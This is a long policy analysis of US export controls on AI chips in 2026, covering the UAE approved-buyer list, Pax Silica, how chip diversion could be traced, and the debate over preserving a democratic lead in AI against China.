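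As the firms summarise it, the exemption applies if either the consignee or the end user is American, so an American cloud company in Malaysia might qualify even if some of its customers are not American. The separate limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies would still apply.

### The approved list in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has an unusual arrangement. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, which is generally for close US allies and partners, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips. Only buyers on a published list can receive them without one. The list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), contains:

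- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42, an Emirati AI company, and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for an advisory opinion, for which BIS would consider their compliance record and US security interests. Other private Emirati companies can apply the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process new and "undefined", so applicants don't know what evidence will be enough.

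The November rule kept the list. Buyers not on it need a licence, but BIS applies a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

BIS's reasons for trusting the UAE have little to do with tracing chips. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) lists the US-UAE military partnership and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion. It also connects the arrangement to a May 2025 agreement under which the UAE matches its own AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Those matching investments may benefit the American economy, but they don't show where the chips in the UAE are.

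The list's one strict condition is that the ultimate consignee and all end users must be on it, as Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) explains. Conventus Law (2026) advises exporters to confirm this and to keep up their usual checks on end use and records. This condition is stricter than the American-parent exemption, but an exporter can generally check it only for the end users it knows about when it ships.

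### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The two broader partnerships encourage trade between trusted countries, but neither replaces an export licence.

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, data services, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. They must name the target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department selects packages, which can then get government help such as loans and guarantees.

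The order does not require anyone to trace individual chips, but a package could make tracing easier if its American members keep running the data centre after the sale, because they would control both the hardware and the customer accounts. That advantage disappears if they hand the data centre over to a local operator. The programme's effect on provenance therefore depends more on contracts than on the order.

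Pax Silica is a political declaration on technology supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. The first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February, by which time Greece had also joined. The State Department has continued to recruit, so the declaration may have more members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, contributed to the first meeting as a guest.

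The signatories promise to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, work with trusted ones and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. They also want to counter dumping and overcapacity. But the declaration has no test for a trusted supplier, no reporting duty and no penalty, so a signatory could keep buying untraced memory chips without breaking any specific commitment.

Signing has not protected members from American suspicion either. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS listed it among the five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Israel signed at the same time, but its chip designers still can't get the temporary "authorised" status that German ones can. BIS may be right about both countries, but it and the State Department mean different things by "trusted partner".

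### What each arrangement asks for

| Arrangement | Who is trusted | Evidence | Reporting | After a breach | Are chips traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule tiers (never enforced) | 18 allies fully, most others up to a cap | Alliances and government agreements | Mostly through licensing | Export penalties | No, only deliveries counted |
| Validated data centres (abolished November 2026) | Approved companies | Security standards and inspections | Regular company reports | Loss of status, export penalties | Partly, through inventories by country |
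| American-parent exemption | US-owned buyers in five countries | Location of headquarters | Monthly, by model and quantity | Licence needed, export penalties | No |
| UAE list | Government agencies and ten named companies | Defence ties, promises and compliance record | Exporter keeps records | Possible removal, export penalties | No |
| American AI Exports Program | Selected groups of companies | Their proposal | Depends on the terms of support | Possible loss of support; export law still applies | No |
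| Pax Silica | Signatory governments | A signature | None | No legal penalty | No |

A wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also put companies on the Entity List. In November it blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several companies affiliated with Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

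The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the November rule. The Commerce Department may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system for those countries, but all of these penalties depend on somebody noticing the breach.

### A server that moves to a sister company

Suppose an Emirati company on the approved list receives 1,000 servers, each with eight Blackwell GPUs, at its data centre in Abu Dhabi. A few months later it passes one server to a sister company in Dubai that is not on the list.

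Under US export law, a change of end user within a country counts as a transfer, so the company needed a licence. It didn't apply for one, though it would probably have got it, given the presumption of approval. The result would be different for a listed American company such as Amazon, whose listing covers its subsidiaries. One Amazon subsidiary in the UAE could pass a server to another without a licence.

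Most of the existing records would not reveal the move. The export documents correctly name the Abu Dhabi company as the buyer. The exporter checked the end users before shipping, and they were all on the list. UAE customs may have no record because the server never left the country. If BIS had a report like the one it requires for American-owned buyers in Malaysia, the report would list 1,000 servers of a certain model. An inspector could count the machines and find 999, but a spare server of the same model, or a convincing replica, would bring the count back to 1,000.

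A list of serial numbers would help if the inspector checked enough of them. An inspector who checks 50 servers at random from the list of 1,000 has a 5% chance of picking the missing one. If ten servers had moved, the chance of picking at least one would be about 40%. Requesting a signed reply from all 8,000 GPUs would work much better, because the eight GPUs in a single missing server would either fail to reply or reply from elsewhere.

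Signal delay might show that the chips had moved between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which are roughly 80 miles apart. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so the verifier would need well-placed servers nearby. If the sister company rented the next hall in the same building, no location check would detect the move.

In both cases, a register linking each GPU's certified identity to its approved holder, site and user would reveal the move. Both companies would have to sign an entry at each handover, and BIS or the manufacturer would have to check the register against signed replies and the data centre's customer accounts, because the two companies could otherwise leave the handover out. No current arrangement requires such a register. NIST's traceability scheme could provide the format, although its 2025 draft did not cover this kind of handover.

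### What partners object to

#### Sovereignty

The European Commission welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule, which its spokesperson said would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule divided the EU's single market by placing Germany in the top tier while subjecting Poland and Portugal to caps.

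One reply is that governments already sort each other this way. The EU's own draft cybersecurity law would let the Commission designate countries of concern and exclude their suppliers. The Commission could answer that it plans to judge countries by the risk they pose, and that Poland, a NATO member, poses little. That seems to me a fair objection to the US tiers, which grouped Poland with countries that had no alliance with Washington.

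According to Legal 500, the November rule requires a licence for shipments to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is, while the Diffusion Rule would have covered the whole world.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, raised a more practical complaint on 1 December, telling parliament that the government lacked the information it needed to enforce the American restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Business Times. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers, so that customs officials can record them and watch for onward shipments. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, but the requirement only helps if officials know which companies have the chips.

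Washington is threatening countries that tolerate evasion, so it has good reason to share what it collects. It might fear that a leaked list would help smugglers or expose Nvidia's customers. It could reduce that risk by giving Malaysian customs only the names, sites and quantities.

#### Cost

The Commerce Department drafted another worldwide system of export rules for AI hardware in early 2026 and withdrew it in March. The draft set stricter conditions for larger purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to disclose how they used the chips and accept on-site inspections by US officials. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed assurances from that country's government and would have had to invest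 in American AI infrastructure.

If the investment had to match the foreign project dollar for dollar, as it reportedly did for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, buyers would have needed twice the money. The investor would own part of an American data centre in return, so Tom's Hardware overstates the burden by treating this as a doubling of the cost. The requirement would still have shut out buyers who could afford only one project. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the draft was at an early stage and was not settled policy.

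Withdrawing the draft removed both the investment and the inspections, which would have helped most with tracing and cost far less.

#### Rules that change with the government

Critics of the Diffusion Rule warned that customers would turn elsewhere. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Seven Republican senators similarly argued that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. The rule's defenders replied that strict controls were necessary to preserve America's advantage in computing power. Buyers' ability to switch to Chinese chips is also limited for now, because no Chinese manufacturer makes high-bandwidth memory in volume.

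The warning about reliability has held up better. Since January 2025, the US government has published, shelved and rescinded the Diffusion Rule, drafted and withdrawn a replacement, and put the November rule into effect three days after releasing it. Some of these changes happened under the same President. A data centre may take years to build and pay for, so its owners could reasonably prefer a strict but lasting rule to a generous one that might be withdrawn.

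The November rule may not last either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A company could cite both facts in a court challenge to the rule. The government can reply that the rule controls the chips themselves, which have always been subject to US export law, and that companies accept this when they buy them.

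Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the limits on remote access it is now considering. More immediately, G42 and Core42 have to plan their purchases without knowing whether they will still be approved after 6 April.

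## The argument for protecting a democratic lead in AI

Export rules on AI chips cost American companies sales and irritate countries that Washington wants as partners. The usual defence is that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued this in the most detail. The case has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive military and economic power to whoever leads in it.
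2. Computing power limits who can build it.
3. Democracies control the supply of the chips that provide computing power.
4. Export controls can preserve that advantage at an acceptable cost.

If all four claims are true, democracies should share chips and chipmaking tools with one another and deny them to China. But someone could accept the first three and still think export controls backfire. The argument also depends on the favoured side being democratic and using its power well, which some critics doubt.

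### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked readers to imagine a data centre that did the work of 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom could work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research, and so on. He thinks a country with such AI could have the same military advantage over one three years behind as US Marines of the Second World War would have over medieval swordsmen.

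Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also argues that AI could do much of the work of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited their reach. The paper illustrates the stakes with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model before Anthropic did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had it first.

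Amodei's comparison depends on a gap of three years. Anthropic's best case for 2028 is a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the company puts today's lead at "at least several months". A few months could still matter a great deal in hacking, where the side that finds a flaw first can patch it or exploit it, but a temporary advantage in one field is much less than decisive power. Amodei also compares AI to nuclear weapons, which only the United States had for four years after 1945. That monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

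Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Anthropic partly concedes this point, since it thinks China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Bauschard's harder question is why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that factories and logistics no longer matter.

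Anthropic's second reason for wanting a lead is that it would leave time for caution. If American and Chinese companies were level, each would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he worried about an evenly matched race. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asked Congress on 30 November 2026 to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, partly so that American companies could develop their models more carefully.

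A lead results in more caution only if companies are willing to give up some of it. Anthropic has given up a little by postponing the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable model can help to build its successors. If the lead is about seven months, one such wait could use up to three months of it.

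President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). So export controls could widen the lead without making anyone more careful.

### Does computing power decide who can build it?

Anthropic accepts that talent, data and good algorithms matter, but considers them useless without enough chips. Finding better algorithms takes chips too, because researchers have to run experiments. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The word "controllable" matters because a government can stop a shipment of GPUs much more easily than it can stop Chinese engineers from developing better algorithms.

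The main difficulty for this premise is that Chinese models are close behind American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This is a slightly different comparison, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

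Both estimates are now about a year old. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that ranked above most American ones, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). In late September the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Such scores cover only released models, and a company can train a model to do well on familiar tests.

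China is only months behind the United States in AI despite having far less computing power. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get American computing power and American models anyway. It says some use smuggled chips, some rent chips abroad, and others use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers in bulk and training a weaker one on them. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

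If a company can copy much of a model's ability from its answers, a practice called distillation, taking away its chips won't be enough to keep it behind. Anthropic replies that tighter controls would hamper distillation too, because it needs a minimum amount of computing power, but doesn't give a figure for that minimum.

The premise may also be impossible to disprove. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made controls on chips even more important. If people take a large gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that the controls work, and a small one as evidence that they need tightening, they can't use the gap to judge whether the controls are a good idea. The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies may provide a fairer test. If BIS enforces it and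 Chinese models keep pace through 2027, computing power probably matters less than Anthropic thinks, or distillation matters more.

### Do democracies control the chips?

This premise has the best evidence. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that forecasts Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.

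The percentages compare only two companies, so they leave out Google's and Amazon's chips on one side and smaller Chinese designers on the other. Huawei's share can also fall without its output falling. It would halve if Nvidia doubled its output in 2027 and Huawei's stayed the same. Anthropic advocates the controls and chose figures that support them. Still, Huawei's output would have to be many times larger than forecast to change the conclusion.

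Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. That is lower than the 25-to-one ratio implied by Huawei's 4%, but the two figures measure different things, because Chinese companies can also use chips that Huawei didn't make.

The United States does not control the chip supply alone, though. The New York Times' *Editorial roundup* (2026) credits America's lead in chips to its partnership with allies in Europe and Asia. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make essential chipmaking tools, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore bear part of the cost of a policy that Washington designs. The Match Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to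 the annual defence bill, would give US officials a period to negotiate with allies and then apply American controls abroad.

Taiwan is the weakest point, because a blockade could take away the democratic side's advantage in chips without any change in export policy.

### Do the controls backfire?

The main argument against export controls, which Nvidia has long made, is that they help Huawei. AI developers write their software for particular chips, usually Nvidia's. If Chinese developers can't buy those, they have to make their software work on Huawei's. Huawei then gains revenue, experience making chips in volume and thousands of engineers who find faults in its software. In time it could sell better chips around the world and draw other countries away from American technology. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the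 strongest argument against the China hawks, and Jensen Huang repeated it to members of Congress on 1 December, in the middle of the smuggling scandal. Nvidia's supporters add that legal sales pay for research.

In December 2025 Trump accepted a version of this argument and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS set the conditions in January 2026. Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

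What happened next is the best evidence available on both sides of the argument, but the numbers don't fit together well:

| Chips | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, 2024 | About 140,000 | CNAS median estimate, with a very wide range |
| Made by Huawei, 2025 | At most 200,000 | A US official's estimate |
| Approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | Nvidia and AMD licences, not deliveries |
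| Waiting in Hong Kong, late 2026 | About 600,000 | H200s without Beijing's permission to enter mainland China |

The approval figures come from licensing data that a House committee released in November, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In six months, the government approved more than four times as many chips as Huawei could make in a year, and more than six times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. If all the chips had arrived, licensing would have increased China's computing power far more than the smuggling that BIS was trying to stop.

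Most of the approved H200s did not reach China, at least at first. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, from a product family that includes the H200. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. The 600,000 chips that Financial Express, citing Reuters, places in Hong Kong are much harder to explain, because that quarter's sales would work out to only $4,000 for each of them. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or one of the figures is wrong.

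Beijing's behaviour seriously weakens Nvidia's argument. China has restricted H200 imports to make its technology companies buy domestic processors, and it reportedly told state-funded data centres in 2025 to stop using foreign AI chips. Huawei therefore has a protected home market whether or not Washington allows sales. Beijing can let in enough American chips to cover shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

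Export controls both help and hinder China's chip industry. Denying China chips gives Huawei more customers, and strong local demand helped SMIC reach record revenue in 2026, but the controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra customers help it little. The objection that controls speed up China's chip industry would become much stronger if those factories learned to make advanced chips in volume, so the controls on tools are probably more important than the controls on chips over the long run.

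Anthropic points out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls, which weakens the claim that Washington provoked them. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who denied that importing American chips would slow China's self-sufficiency. But that executive wanted to buy the chips, so he had a reason to play down the concern.

The claim about research money looks weak for now. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but there is no sign that its research has suffered.

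#### Critics of the H200 decision in both parties

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have jointly demanded a national-security review of Nvidia's licences for China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "very naive" about the country. Scissors and Wong (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

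The Commerce Department's approval of a company called New Matrix to buy H200s illustrates the critics' point about checking buyers. The New York Times visited the company's listed address near Beijing and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Chinese corporate records linked the company's owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front. There may be an innocent explanation, but the vetting form for foundries is meant to catch empty offices like this one.

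The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over licences. As Eastland describes it, the ban starts one generation above the H200, the chip that caused the argument, so H200 sales might continue unless Congress blocked the licences.

Nvidia's position has shifted since it stopped selling licensed H200s, and it has signalled that it could support limits on exports to US adversaries. At the Senate hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, Banks's bill to give American buyers first claim on chips. Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

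### Who counts as democratic?

OpenAI has used the word "democratic" as prominently as Anthropic has. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. In May 2025 the company started OpenAI for Countries, which helps foreign governments build data centres as part of what it calls democratic AI. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers hold power.

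OpenAI applies "democratic" to how people use AI, including their freedom to choose how they work with it and limits on governments that would use it to amass control. A monarchy could in principle meet those conditions, but nobody seems to check whether one does. BIS approved the UAE's government agencies as chip buyers without asking how they would use AI on their own population.

Members of Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips freely, but would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei suggests banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government purchases of bulk personal data for surveillance. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards. No current American arrangement, including Pax Silica, sets any such condition. Someone could therefore support Amodei's coalition but oppose the one Washington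 is building.

Other critics distrust the companies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* sums up Amodei's case as a choice between American and Chinese owners of all-powerful AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing the same month. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article by the state newspaper Global Times republished by People's Daily Online, mainly accuses Amodei of having a commercial motive.

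Anthropic would gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, just as Nvidia would gain from selling them more. These interests are a good reason to check both companies' figures, but they don't show who is right. Amodei writes that he doubts AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies.

American chip policy has also been less democratic than the slogan implies. The Business Times says it depends largely on personal ties between Trump and a few chief executives. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. Nobody has publicly shown that the gift led to the approval.

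These criticisms weaken the label more than the comparison with China. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition and mass data collection to control people in Xinjiang, and Chinese voters cannot remove it. American voters can at least change who oversees these decisions. In November 2026 they gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that cover Nvidia and chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

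### What rules on origin add to a lead

The argument for protecting a democratic lead in AI mostly supports export rules, which keep advanced chips away from China. Rules on where chips come from, such as the ban on buying SMIC, CXMT and YMTC chips, are meant to keep the domestic supply safe and don't reduce China's computing power. If a federal office replaces a CXMT memory chip with one from Micron, CXMT may lose a little revenue, but Chinese AI companies still have as many GPUs as before.

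Rules on origin help to protect an existing lead, for example by making it harder to steal model weights through a doctored server. They also matter for electricity, because a utility that lost access to Chinese transformer parts might be unable to power a new data centre. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* includes raw materials, energy equipment, older chips and telecoms gear in the competition over AI. American rules on origin have grown fastest in those areas, and China is stronger in several of them.

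The two aims can conflict, most clearly over rare earths, which China can withhold in response to a tighter export rule. Washington gave up some denial abroad in return for supply at home by keeping the Affiliates Rule suspended during the trade truce. A contractor following the July defence order may find a Chinese magnet in its radar, and dependence on such parts is one reason BIS might not enforce its own rule.

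With memory chips, the conflict would develop more slowly. Samsung and SK hynix need American equipment to keep their Chinese plants up to date. Tighter controls on tools would stop China from learning from the plants or seizing advanced machines there. But if the plants fell behind, buyers would have less Korean memory available just as federal contractors had to stop using CXMT memory. Prices would probably rise, and private customers, whom the purchasing ban doesn't cover, might buy more from CXMT.

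Southeast Asia has a similar problem. Malaysia is a major centre for packaging and testing chips, and companies moving this work out of China may well choose it. That would reduce dependence on China, but chips could also be diverted through Malaysia in breach of export controls. The import restrictions that Washington has threatened could hit the same Malaysian plants that American buyers had turned to for chips packaged outside China.
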